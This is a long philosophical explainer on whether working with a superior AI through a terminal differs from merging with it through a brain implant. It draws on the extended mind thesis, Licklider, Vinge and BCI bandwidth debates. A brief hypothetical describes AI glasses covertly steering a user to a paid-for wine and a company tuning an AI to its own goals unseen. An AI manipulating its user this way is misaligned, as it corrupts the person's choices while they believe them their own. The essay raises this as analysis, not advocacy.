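# Whether using a superior AI through a terminal amounts to merging with it

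## What the question asks

Human–AI merger is the idea that a person and an AI could become a single thinker or agent, instead of two parties that communicate. People usually picture this happening through surgery, with an implant that joins the brain to the machine. But people already work with AI through a terminal, meaning any screen, keyboard or voice channel that reaches them through the ordinary senses. If the person relies for most of the thinking on a superior AI, meaning one that outperforms them at nearly every part of their shared task, it is not obvious what the surgery would add.

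For example, a scientist might want a battery electrolyte that survives very cold winters and give the problem to a superior AI. While it works, the AI asks her twenty yes-or-no questions. Some are about facts only she has, such as whether a faulty sensor could have caused the odd reading from last March. Others are about what she wants, such as whether she would accept a shorter battery life for a lower price, and a few ask for a hunch. Then the AI shows her a result, and she approves it or sends it back.

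In version A she does all this at a terminal. In version B she uses an implant. She becomes aware of each question without reading or hearing it, answers by thinking yes or no, and receives the result the same way she receives the questions. The questions, answers and result are identical in both versions. This restriction is artificial, since a real implant might carry much more, but without it nobody could tell whether a difference between the versions came from how the information was communicated or from what was communicated.

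The restriction also limits how much she can contribute once the work has begun. Twenty yes-or-no answers can form 2²⁰ (1,048,576) patterns, so her answers can steer the AI towards at most about a million different results. Her approval adds one more yes or no at the end. This limit is the same in both versions, but her actual contribution may be smaller, because an AI could ask her all twenty questions and arrive at the same electrolyte whatever she replied.

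### Where the question comes from

The pairing of terminal and implant goes back to *The Merge*, a short 2017 essay by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He wrote that the merge could take many forms. People could plug electrodes into their brains, or "we could all just become really close friends with a chatbot." He did not explain why these count as forms of one thing. He thought the merge had already started because phones determine what people do, social media feeds determine how they feel and search engines determine what they think. This is evidence that machines influence people, not that the two form one thinker. He wanted a merge because he believed that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so humans and machines had better be "one team", though a team normally has several members. The essay uses "merge" to mean influence, alliance and fusion, and much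 of the later confusion about merging already appears in it.

Émile Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, discusses the essay critically and cites Altman's 2016 remark that "the full-on-crazy version" would be to upload human brains into the cloud. Uploading raises separate problems because it would replace the brain, whereas versions A and B leave the brain in place and connect it to something else.

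The hope for a close partnership is much older. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) took his model from the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The larva lives and feeds in the ovary of the fig, and the tree cannot reproduce without the insect, but they are still two organisms. Licklider hoped that brains and computers would be coupled "very tightly" and would think as no human brain had ever thought, but he gave them different jobs. People would set the goals, formulate the hypotheses and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between. When he tracked his own working hours, he found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, through tasks such as searching, calculating and plotting graphs.

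The scientist with her electrolyte has nearly the reverse arrangement, in which the AI formulates the hypotheses and she fills the gaps. Licklider knew of systems like this, in which people mainly did what engineers had failed to automate. He suggested calling them "humanly extended machines" and denied that they were symbiotic. He also expected symbiosis to be temporary, lasting perhaps 10 years or perhaps 500, before machines outdid the brain in most of its functions.

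Thirty-three years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) listed intimate interfaces among the possible routes to superhuman intelligence, and called this route intelligence amplification. He thought that if the interface became close enough, one could reasonably count its *users* as superhumanly intelligent. He remarked that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks in any written intelligence test. The difficulty is whether the credit belongs to the person or to the pair. Vinge also considered direct links to the brain. He guessed that even 100 bits per second would be of great use to stroke patients, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million. All of the scientist's answers would pass through the slower link in about a fifth of a second. He also suggested that the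 bandwidth of a connection might one day mark the line between oneself and others. Yet the same essay gives a reason to doubt that a superior machine could ever be an extension of its user, since it would be no more humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

### The two arrangements in late 2026

Version A is now ordinary practice in some fields. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, present faster algorithms for two textbook problems, deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero and finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, discovered the key algorithm. The two computer scientists, who had tried similar approaches without success, then worked to understand, simplify and extend it. Understanding an AI's result can take longer than it did there.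 An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, fills 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects that mathematicians will need years to reconstruct its ideas.

Version B does not exist yet, but brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) do. A BCI records brain activity to control a computer, stimulates the brain, or does both. The implant made by Elon Musk's company Neuralink records brain activity through fine electrode threads, and software turns the signals that go with an intended movement into commands for a computer (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*). A little over 30 people had taken part in Neuralink's studies by November 2026, when the company announced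 US approval for a larger trial. Chinese regulators approved an implant from the company Neuracle for clinical use in March. Yicai Global's *China’s Brain–Computer Interface Sector Gains Momentum* (2026) reports that about 120 people there have lived with an implant for more than a month.

Version B is still a thought experiment, although journalists sometimes describe these devices as if they were examples of it. Ashlee Vance, in *The Merge*, a magazine profile of Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, contrasts people who talk to AI through chat windows with a man who would have it "fused right into his brain". Arbaugh gained the power to move a cursor by thinking, but he still looks at the screen to see what the cursor has done. If he took the scientist's place, the result would be version A with a different input device. *Simulating "Neural Integration" of Human and AI through Mechanistic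 Interpretability*, a project from the MIT Media Lab, gives the immaturity of the interfaces as one reason why nobody can yet study real neural integration directly.

### Equivalent for what?

Functionalism is the theory of mind that bears most directly on the comparison. It holds that what makes something a thought, a desire or a pain is the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) uses pain as an admittedly simple example. Pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire for the pain to stop, anxiety, and wincing or moaning. A certain kind of nerve activity may play that role in humans. If something else played it in a Martian made of silicon, the Martian would, on this view, also be in pain.

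Functionalism requires more than the right behaviour. An actor can wince and moan without being in pain, so the inner states and their relations to one another must be right too. An early version of the theory made this precise by borrowing the idea of a machine table, a list of rules of the form "if the system is in state *Sᵢ* and receives input *Iⱼ*, it moves to state *Sₖ* and produces output *Oₗ*". In this version, a mental state is one of the *S*'s, defined by its place in the whole table.

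Two arrangements are functionally equivalent if their parts play the same causal roles, whatever they are made of and wherever they are. A functionalist therefore can't call version B a merger just because its link runs inside the skull, or deny that version A is one just because light and air lie between the scientist and her screen. This doesn't settle the question, because whether the two versions are equivalent depends on how finely one describes their parts.

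At the coarsest level, the scientist and the AI together are a system that takes in a problem and produces an electrolyte. Versions A and B are equivalent at that level, but so is a version in which the AI asks her nothing and finds the same electrolyte, which suggests that this kind of equivalence doesn't show much. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) illustrates this with a lookup table, which stores an output for each input, and a recurrent neural system, in which activity feeds back on itself. The two can give the same outputs over a range of inputs while having almost nothing in common internally. The paper adds that a formal description of a system's states cannot by itself show which level of detail is right; that depends on what the comparison is for.

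The coarse level is enough for getting a good electrolyte, but not for finding out who decided. Suppose the AI had settled on its compound before the first question, so that her answers made no difference. The transcript might match, word for word, that of a session in which her fourteenth answer ruled out a cheaper compound. To tell the two sessions apart, one has to ask what would have happened if she had answered differently. At a terminal she can at least see which key she pressed, but in Version B something has to turn her brain activity into a yes or a no. *Large Language Models as a Semantic Interface and Ethical Mediator* (2026) describes a design in which a language model interprets the signals from an implant, and it warns that the user's intention may change on the way.

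Consciousness is harder, because theories disagree about whether it depends on function. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes three small systems that each count eight inputs and then give an output, passing through equivalent sequences of overall states. But their internal parts affect one another differently, and integrated information theory ties consciousness to that causal structure, so it assigns them different degrees and kinds of integration. Computational functionalism, as *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) explains, instead holds that systems with the same function have the same experience. A person's answer to whether versions A and B could differ in who is conscious will depend on which theory they accept, and no one has settled which is right.

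Responsibility follows yet another pattern. Alman and Vassilevska Williams state that they take full responsibility for their paper, although Claude both found the central algorithm and verified the main results in Lean. They have some justification for saying so because of what they did afterwards, which included reading the AI's output before publishing it. Taking responsibility would have meant less if they hadn't read it, even though the theorems would still have been true.

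These distinctions matter for assessing *Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026), which proposes that an AI becomes part of a user's cognition when the two adapt to each other, are causally coupled, and meet a test of functional equivalence. The paper argues that anyone who disagrees must either reject functionalism or name something specific that is still missing. That is a fair demand, but what is missing may depend on whether the question is about minds, agents or control.

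### One mind, one agent, or a say in the outcome

People who ask whether someone has merged with an AI may want to know whether there is now one mind, a single subject that does the thinking and perhaps the feeling. They may want to know whether there is one agent, a single thing that acts on its aims and judgements. Or they may be asking about the human's agency, that is, whether she can still form her own aims and judgements and whether acting on them makes a difference to what happens.

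Sharing a mind, being one agent and having a decisive say don't always go together. A company can sign contracts, pursue a strategy and change its plans, so there is a decent case for calling it one agent, yet few people think its employees share a mind. A client and her lawyer are two minds and two agents, and the lawyer knows far more about the law, but the client can block a settlement by refusing it, so she has a decisive say without any merger. It is also conceivable to merge and have little say. If the scientist's memories and feelings became part of a vastly larger mind that would have reached every one of its conclusions without them, there might be one mind, but the scientist would have almost no say in what it did.

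So a person could prove that version B creates one mind and leave it open whether the scientist has gained or lost by it. Equally, a person could show that she controls the outcome in version A without showing that she has merged with anything. Four positions compete over the two versions, and they differ partly in which of these questions their defenders treat as central:

- A terminal can already extend the mind, so the AI in version A may be a literal part of the scientist's thinking if she relies on it in the right way.
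- Only neural integration, a link that reads from and writes to the brain without passing through senses or muscles, could join the two into one thinker.
- The AI remains another agent in both versions, and a closer channel to another agent is still a channel to somebody or something else.
- The joining is real but runs the other way: the AI does the thinking, and the scientist becomes a component that it consults.

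## The argument that a terminal already extends the mind

The case for saying that the scientist in version A has already merged with the AI rests on the extended mind thesis. Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued in *The extended mind* that things outside the body can be literal parts of a person's mind when they play the right role. At the time, philosophers were thinking of aids like notebooks and pocket calculators.

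### Three ways to rotate a shape

Clark and Chalmers begin with three people in front of computer screens. Each sees flat geometric shapes and has to judge whether they would fit into the sockets on the screen. The first person rotates each shape in her head. The second can do the same or press a button that rotates the shape on the screen, which is quicker. The third lives in a "cyberpunk future" and has a neural implant that rotates shapes as fast as the second person's computer. She still has to choose between the implant and her ordinary imagination, because the two make different demands on her attention.

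Turning a shape in one's head is clearly thinking. The implant does the same job in the same place, so it would be odd to say that a person using it is doing less thinking. The button also does the same job, except that the work is divided between a person and a computer. Anyone who counts using the implant as thinking, but not using the button, therefore needs a reason. That reason can't be that the implant is inside the skull, because the argument is about whether the skull is the mind's boundary.

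Two of the three cases are real. In the computer game Tetris, shapes fall down the screen and the player has to steer them into gaps. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that rotating a shape by 90 degrees on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including about 200 to select the button, compared with about 1,000 to rotate it mentally. Players also rotate a shape to find out whether it fits, before they know where it will go. Kirsh and Maglio call this an epistemic action, meaning one that changes the world to make thinking easier. A pragmatic action, such as pouring cement into a hole in a dam, is done for the change itself.

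Under Clark and Chalmers's parity principle, a process that would count as cognitive if it happened in the head also counts as cognitive when it happens outside the head.

The button and the implant are small-scale examples of versions A and B, and the principle is better at showing that the two versions are alike than that either is a merger. A sceptic might think that a rotation chip would be a gadget that happened to sit in a skull, and that its owner would use its output as she uses a calculator's. He could agree that the button and the chip are on a par, and so that surgery makes no difference, but conclude that neither is part of anyone's mind. To conclude instead that both are, one must also judge that the chip's work would be the owner's own thinking. Clark and Chalmers do judge this, and they take the same view of memory modules that people might one day plug into their brains when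 they need them.

The principle is harder to apply to a superior AI than to a Tetris button, because brains can already rotate shapes. Hernández-Orallo and Vold, in *AI Extenders* (2019), point out that an argument from similarity fails when the outside resource gives people abilities that no brain could have by itself. A defender can answer that the principle concerns what we would say if the process went on in a head, whether or not any actual head could manage it. But then it is less obvious what we would say. If a chip in the scientist's skull designed an electrolyte by a method she couldn't follow and then made her aware of the formula, many people would hesitate to say that she had thought of it. Some later defenders no longer rely on similarity. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), describe a second wave of theorists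 who hold that an outside resource can be part of a cognitive process by complementing the brain, without copying anything it does.

### Otto's notebook

A critic could accept all this and still deny that the mind extends. Perhaps some processing goes on outside the head while beliefs, desires and experiences stay inside. Clark and Chalmers allow that this may be true of experiences but deny that it is true of beliefs.

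Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down what he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. When he hears about the exhibition, he looks up the museum's address in the notebook and walks to 53rd Street too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, since people keep their beliefs while thinking about other things. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry played the same role for him as memory did for her. They then imagine a twin, identical to Otto from the skin inwards, who wrote 51st Street in his notebook by mistake and so walks there instead. They conclude that the two men have different beliefs because their notebooks contain different addresses.

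Four features make Otto's case a clear one for Clark and Chalmers. The scientist's case shares only some of them.

| Condition | Otto and his notebook | The scientist and her AI |
|---|---|---|
| Constancy | He rarely acts without consulting it where it is relevant | Met if she takes most such problems to the AI, but not if this is a one-off |
| Easy access | He can look things up without difficulty | Met while the AI is available |
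| Automatic endorsement | He accepts what he reads there | Not met if she examines the result before approving it |
| Past endorsement | Each entry is there because he once consciously accepted it | Not met, because the result is new to her |

Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether belief requires past endorsement, since people can perhaps acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. If one drops that condition, and the scientist uses the AI regularly, whether it is part of her mind depends on how she treats what it gives her.

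Several objections to counting Otto's notebook entry as a belief are also natural reasons to prefer an implant. One is that a notebook is easier to lose than a memory. Clark and Chalmers reply that drink or surgery could interfere with Inga's memory too, and that what counts is whether the information is there when its owner needs it.

Inga's memory probably also has a much faster connection to the rest of her thinking than Otto's notebook has to his. Clark and Chalmers test whether this matters by imagining Lucy, a friend of Inga whose biological memory has only a low-grade link to her central processes. Lucy may retrieve the address less efficiently, but she clearly believes that the museum is on 53rd Street. They would be more reluctant to call it a belief if she had to struggle for the address, with mixed results, or needed a psychotherapist's help to recover it. Exchanging twenty yes-or-no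 answers and one result is nowhere near that difficult, whatever the speeds of the two links.

Otto also has to read his notebook, whereas Inga just remembers, which is very close to the difference between versions A and B. Clark and Chalmers think anyone who objects on this ground is assuming what they set out to prove. If Otto and his notebook are one system, information passing from the page to his brain moves within that system, and he isn't perceiving something outside it. Looking something up does feel different from remembering it, but the robot in *The Terminator* recalls information as a display in his field of vision, and that hardly seems a reason to deny that he has beliefs. By the same reasoning, version B would change how it feels to receive the electrolyte without changing whose thought it was.

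Clark and Chalmers also consider whether another thinker's states could be part of one's own mind, and "see no reason why not, in principle", given enough trust, reliance and access. In an unusually interdependent couple, one partner could serve the other as the notebook serves Otto. A waiter could hold a regular customer's beliefs about his favourite meals. Language is the main link in such cases, so on this view a mind can be extended through words. However, the waiter knows things about the customer and Otto's entries came from Otto, whereas a superior AI would mostly supply things that the scientist never knew.

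### From a notebook to an AI

Clark has since applied the thesis to AI. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he writes that it is our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems that "fluidly incorporate non-biological resources", and that recognising this should change how we think about AI's threats and promises. This is a good answer to anyone who finds thinking with a machine unnatural. But a general human tendency to build such systems can't show that any particular person and AI have merged.

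Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, reversed the question by asking whether a chatbot could itself be an extended system. They built one, Digital Andy, from an OpenAI language model and 58 of Clark's publications, divided into passages and stored in a database that looks rather like Otto's notebook. When a user types a question, an app converts it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and sends them to the model with the question.

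One difficulty was that the model had already learned some of Clark's philosophy in training. With its default instructions and no database, it answered "Who is Otto?" with a remark about the name's Germanic origins. When the researchers told it to impersonate Clark, it identified Otto correctly, still without the database. They decided this overlap didn't rule out extension, because someone who can do long multiplication in her head may still be thinking on paper when she uses paper.

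Paul Smart and his two co-authors had more trouble with the question of who starts the search. Otto decides to open his notebook, but Digital Andy's model only receives what the app sends it. All the processing begins and ends with the app, so one could just as well call the model part of the app's extended system. The paper concludes that Digital Andy is not an extended system. A footnote attributes this view to Smart, the lead author, and notes that the three disagree about how much the problem matters. A model that starts its own searches would avoid this problem.

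If it does matter who starts the exchange, the scientist's position is mixed. She takes the problem to the AI and receives the result, so the whole process begins and ends with her, as it does with Otto. But during the work the AI decides when to consult her, which never happens to the person with the rotation button.

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo see another difference between an AI and a notebook. An AI can help form an intention and then help carry it out. In their example, a speaker wants to say that the philosopher Gilles Deleuze is inspiring but that his writing is too something, and can't find the word. A colleague suggests "abstruse", and the speaker uses it and carries on, because it is the word he wanted even though he didn't come up with it. An AI could make the same kind of suggestion, and they call the result "midtended" cognition because it lies between what a person intends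 from within and what a tool extends. It occurs when a generative system's contributions become a constitutive part of how a person intentionally creates something, and the person keeps some sense of authorship. They compare the experience to working with clay that has begun to shape itself by anticipating the potter's hands.

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo would probably not count the scientist's session as midtention, though the concept sounds like what a defender of version A needs. They rank interactions by depth, meaning how fine-grained the exchange is, from finished products through sentences, words and letters to the body and finally the neurons. They class exchanges of complete units as conversation, and they include much of today's chatbot use in that category. Midtention happens at a finer grain, as when a programmer's software keeps completing her code while she types. Links to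 the neurons would be deeper still. They call this level "introtension" and say it is, luckily, still out of reach for the public.

The scale doesn't clearly separate versions A and B, although it seems to favour implants. The implant in version B touches neurons, but it still carries whole questions, answers or results, so judged by the size of the units exchanged, the exchange is a conversation. A writer at an ordinary keyboard who takes every second word from an AI would be more deeply entangled with it than the scientist is with hers, whether or not she has the implant.

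### Coupling, constitution and the swelling mind

Critics of the extended mind can accept the facts about Tetris and Otto and still deny that these are cases of a mind extending into the world. The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa distinguish coupling, in which two things affect each other, from constitution, in which one is part of the other. A dancer's steps depend on the band from moment to moment, and the band may watch the dancer and adjust, but the band isn't part of the dancer. Similarly, the AI could influence the scientist's thinking at every stage without being part of it.

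Clark and Chalmers count a coupled system as cognitive only when its components jointly govern behaviour in the way that cognition usually does, so that removing the outside component lowers competence as removing part of the brain would. Their defenders can add that the parts of a brain are also coupled to one another, and nobody concludes that each part is outside the mind. Coupling must therefore sometimes make something part of a mind, and critics have to explain when it does without simply assuming that the mind ends at the skull. Critics have proposed tests, such as whether the states involved have meaning of their own or only the meaning that people give them. But a loss of competence when something is removed isn't enough to show that it was part of the mind. If a client's lawyer walks out, the client's competence in court collapses, but few people would conclude that the lawyer was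 part of the client's mind.

Some practical questions may be answerable without settling whether an AI is part of its user's mind. Bye and Kuhlmann (2026), in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, consider people who do much of their thinking in long conversations with AI. They leave open where being coupled to a mind ends and being part of it begins, but argue that anyone who systematically disrupts such a person's reasoning environment owes a justification even if the AI only supported the person's thinking. Clark and Chalmers had suggested that interfering with someone's environment might sometimes matter morally as much as interfering with the person.

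Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, grants that extended cognition is possible but asks whether the idea helps explain actual people. He objects to inferring that something is part of thinking because thinking depends on it. Fully understanding Germany's invasion of Poland requires knowing about the German economy in the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion. Likewise, psychologists may have to study notebooks and screens to understand thinking, but it doesn't follow that these tools are part of it.

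Rupert compares the thesis with a more modest theory, embedded cognition, which holds that people rely heavily on their surroundings but their thinking stays inside them. He imagines a man who wants to speak to his best friend, the only other living thing in the room. The man doesn't need to search a detailed mental picture of the room for someone who matches her, because he can find her by quickly looking for signs of life. The room makes his problem easier without becoming part of his mind. According to *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, the two theories differ over whether some of what we usually call the environment is literally part of the mind. Rupert argues that if they explain behaviour equally well, we should keep embedded cognition, the more conservative theory.

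Clark and Chalmers had argued that their own view was the simpler one. One could explain Otto's walk by saying that he wants to see the exhibition, believes that the address is in his notebook, and finds 53rd Street written there. They call this "one step too many", because explanations of almost everything he does would need the same extra step. They judge simplicity by the number of steps in each explanation, whereas Rupert judges it by the number of changes to the theory.

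The extra step seems unnecessary for Otto, but it often isn't for the scientist. If she learned that the AI had been wrong about three other compounds, she would start to doubt its result for this one. Any explanation of her doubt would have to mention that the result came from the AI and how much she trusts it. The embedded description fits her as long as she treats the AI as a source that might be mistaken, and the extended description becomes more plausible once she stops.

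Another objection is that if the mind can include a notebook, perhaps it can also include a library or the whole internet. Rupert warns that a loose principle for joining things into systems could produce a huge number of systems, many of them very short-lived, or perhaps only one, since everything is at least indirectly related to everything else. Clark and Chalmers answer that the internet is likely to fail several of their conditions unless a person is "unusually computer-reliant, facile with the technology, and trusting", although certain files on her computer might meet them. They accept that some cases will have no definite answer.

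That reply was easier to defend in 1998. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites Pew Research Center figures in which 31 per cent of adults reported interacting with AI several times a day. For these people, the criteria of constancy and easy access no longer exclude much. That leaves trust to limit what counts as part of the mind, and the argument is weakest on trust.

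### The dilemma of checking

Otto relies on his notebook without checking it, whereas a sensible person checks a language model's output. Margondai and colleagues infer that, by the classical conditions for an extended mind, a model that someone uses well is "consulted, not extended". This creates a dilemma for anyone who wants the scientist to merge with the AI and still judge its conclusions.

Suppose she examines the electrolyte before approving it. She reads the AI's reasons, compares the predicted freezing point with something she knows, and perhaps orders a laboratory test. She is treating the AI like a report from another laboratory, so it is not part of her mind under the condition of automatic endorsement. Now suppose she has stopped examining results and accepts them as she accepts her own memories. The AI may have become part of her mind, but she no longer judges what it supplies,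 and her final approval is a formality. An implant wouldn't change this, because she would still have to either examine the result or accept it without examination.

Otto escapes the dilemma because he checked and accepted each address when he wrote it down, so he can safely accept it again without thinking. The scientist can't have done this with an electrolyte that nobody had thought of before. Past endorsement made Otto's automatic endorsement safe, although it seems harmless to drop as a condition when the belief is about a museum's address.

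Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo give an example of what could go wrong. A diner is choosing a white wine to go with fish, and a voice from his AI glasses suggests one called "Txakoli Generative". It suits the meal and his tastes, and he might have picked it himself had he noticed it on the list. But the same might be true of two other wines, and the makers of this one paid for the promotion. The diner could sincerely feel that he had chosen the wine he wanted, even though the payment determined which one he wanted.

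One reply to the dilemma is that people check their own memories too. A man who seems to remember locking his front door may go back and try the handle, but the memory is still his, so checking something isn't enough to put it outside the mind. Perhaps automatic endorsement only means accepting things by default and looking again when something seems wrong. That is a fair correction, and it means an occasional check wouldn't undo a merger. But if the scientist checks only when something seems wrong, she will miss any errors that look right to her, as a superior AI's errors may. If she routinely reviews every result, as in version A, the comparison with memory fails, because nobody approves their memories one at a time.

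The scientist could also trust the AI on some subjects and not others, accepting its unit conversions and densities without checking them but examining all its answers about safety. Clark and Chalmers allow that another person might meet their criteria in only some domains. The AI would then be part of her mind for some purposes and an adviser for others, and she would keep her own judgment where it mattered most to her. But she would have merged only with the parts of the AI that resemble a calculator, not the parts that make it superior.

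A bolder option is to check the AI instead of each result. She could test its work closely for a year and then rely on it, as people rely on a doctor or an instrument with a good record. She would then be judging the source once, where Otto checked every entry. But the AI would have to stay the same. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo point out that a company could tune an AI to its user's whole personal history and also to the company's own goals, without the user being able to tell.

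A defender of the thesis might also point out that Clark and Chalmers introduced automatic endorsement as a feature of belief and never applied it to rotating shapes. The AI's search could then be part of the scientist's thinking, even if she believed its conclusion only after checking and accepting it. But this makes extension very easy to achieve, since a client who relies on her lawyer could claim the lawyer's overnight research as part of her own thinking.

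Hernández-Orallo and Vold define extension without the endorsement condition. In their account, a cognitive extender is something external that is coupled to a person to enable or improve cognition, and whose benefit disappears when it is absent. Sometimes losing it leaves the person worse off than before she had it, because her own abilities have withered in the meantime. The extender must be constantly present, accessible and reliable, but its user is free to doubt it. In their example of translation, someone who gives a machine a whole novel and gets it back in another language has outsourced the job. If she knows a little of both languages and works through the text with the program, it extends her. Checking its work and correcting it where it fails is part of how the extension works, and the two together do better than either could alone.

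But Hernández-Orallo and Vold consider it crucial that the extender lacks autonomy, because otherwise the person is collaborating with it. This seems to exclude an AI that plans its own search and finds an electrolyte. Cassinadri and Bianchini (2026), in *Varieties and dynamics of cognitive extensions via AI systems*, argue that autonomous AI can extend cognition too. They also deny that extension always improves the user's abilities.

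Even if they are right, the translation example depends on a user who can see where the program fails. In *Enhancement and assessment in the AI age*, Hernández-Orallo imagines a future in which AI has every human skill. The scientist's corrections to the chemistry might then add nothing. Her answers could still matter, because skill in chemistry isn't enough to determine whether she would accept a shorter battery life for a lower price.

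## The argument for neural integration, and the reply that it is only a faster terminal

Versions A and B have the same twenty answers and the same result. People who want to connect the brain to AI would object that this comparison leaves out the reason for the surgery. They expect an implant to convey things that no keyboard can, so quickly that the scientist would no longer notice she was consulting anything. Judging that expectation requires letting the implant do whatever it can do better than a screen.

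### "I got it"

The best-known version of the argument is Elon Musk's, which Tim Urban reported in a 2017 essay on Neuralink. The forum writer niplav quotes the central passage in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*. Musk imagines AI as a "tertiary layer" of the mind, on top of the limbic system, which produces hunger and other urges, and the cortex, which does most of what people call thinking. A hungry person says "I'm hungry" and doesn't mention her limbic system. Likewise, someone whose AI had just solved a problem would say "I got it", not "my AI got it". If the AI disagreed with her plan, the disagreement would be real, but she would experience it as an argument with herself.

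Urban admits that this didn't feel right to him at first. He kept picturing the AI as a voice in his head or a partner he could think with, and it still seemed to be somebody else. One night, while rereading Musk's words, he suddenly found that the idea made sense, and he concluded that the AI would be him. The passage describes a change in what he could imagine but gives no reason for it.

One possible reason comes from how the brain is wired. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that the optic nerve has about a million fibres and can carry up to 100 million bits per second. (A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely.) None of this traffic is in words, and people say that they see a cup, not that their eyes have reported one. Two people in conversation exchange a few words a second and remain two people. Using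 a terminal is more like a conversation than like seeing, so perhaps the AI can become a layer of the scientist's mind only if its connection to her resembles the connections inside her head. This would make sense of Vinge's suggestion that bandwidth might one day mark the line between oneself and others.

niplav thinks the comparison with the limbic system breaks down, because the limbic system isn't more intelligent than the cortex and pursuing different goals, as a superior AI might be. "I got it" is also weak evidence of a merger. The diner whose AI glasses steered him to a sponsored wine would say that he chose it.

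Recent advocates give other reasons for wanting the connection. In *Phase Lock*, a manifesto from October, Pugnet (2026) argues that AI keeps growing more capable while people's ability to direct and understand it does not. Pugnet calls this "the bandwidth problem" and complains that people are trying to steer AI with keyboards, screens and clicks. The manifesto contrasts alignment-by-control, which constrains the machine from outside, with alignment-by-integration, which couples human values and intentions to it directly. Pugnet thinks that control might work for a few years but only integration will last, and that people can set the terms of integration only until AI becomes too powerful to steer. Pugnet calls this period the Phase Lock Window.

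In physics, phase lock happens when an oscillator settles into the rhythm of an outside force. It is an odd image for preserving human agency, since the locked oscillator remains separate but has lost its own rhythm. Pugnet also wants three things from brain-computer interfaces: a blueprint for designing AI, data for teaching it what people value, and a wider channel between mind and machine. Volunteers could provide the blueprint and the data in a laboratory over a few months, but only the wider channel would join a particular person to an AI.

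The entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix argues that competition will push people to get implants. In a news article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society (2026), he tells the TED 2026 audience that a colleague will get an implant first, and that they will hold out, as they did with the smartphone, but eventually give in. "The advantages of integration will be hard to compete with," he says. He may be right about the pressure. But if people have merged with their smartphones, merging doesn't require surgery, and if they haven't, pressure to adopt a device doesn't make it part of them.

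### Rate, delay and access

These arguments conflate three advantages an implant might have over a terminal. The implant might carry more bits per second, shorten the delay between a thought and the AI's response, or give the AI access to a thought before the person has put it into words.

A connection can have one of these advantages without the others. A van full of hard drives moves far more data than a telegraph wire, but it takes all day, and the telegraph responds almost at once. Musk was talking about rate when he said in 2018, "You just can't communicate through your fingers. It's just too slow." His "I got it" also seems to need a short delay, because an answer that arrives after a noticeable wait feels like a reply. Pugnet's hope that AI could learn people's values directly, instead of inferring them from what they write and make, depends on access.

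*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) traces much of the confusion to the word "bandwidth". Engineers use it to mean the number of electrodes and the precision of their recordings. That differs from the number of brain states that software can tell apart, and both differ from the rate at which a person can express something she recognises as her own. Neuralink says it aims to achieve symbiosis with AI through greater bandwidth. According to Jiang, this assumes that better electrodes will bring a matching increase in what people can express.

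### The eye is already a fast connection

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that implants were unlikely to make anyone superintelligent. *SRG 4*, a reading group's guide to the book, lists his reasons: implant surgery is risky, the senses are hard to compete with, and the brain probably has other bottlenecks.

Bostrom mentioned the risks of infection, bleeding and electrodes that move, and he cited a study in which Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than a comparison group on verbal fluency and verbal memory. Some people have since begun using implants at home. But Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, finds that the safety evidence still comes from small and sometimes overlapping groups of patients with incomplete long-term follow-up, and warns against treating any design as generally safe.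 A healthy chemist would want a large benefit before accepting risks that someone who can't speak may reasonably take.

Bostrom doubted that she would get one, because the human retina already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, explain where such a figure comes from. Researchers recorded from seven types of guinea pig retinal cell, estimated about 875,000 bits per second for the whole retina, and scaled this up to the million or so output cells in a human eye. The 100 million bits per second in Zheng and Meister is an upper limit for cells firing unusually fast. On either figure, the eye delivers far more than anyone can read, and a large part of the brain specialises in interpreting it.

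Bostrom argued that sending still more data into the brain wouldn't make a person think much faster unless someone also upgraded the machinery that interprets it, which is almost the whole brain. An artificial replacement for that machinery would amount to a human-level AI, which wouldn't need to be inside a skull.

This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to use an implant to give people knowledge, but it only concerns input. Musk's complaint was about output through the fingers, which is far slower than 10 million bits per second. If people think faster than their hands can convey, an implant could still speed up their output.

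### Ten bits per second

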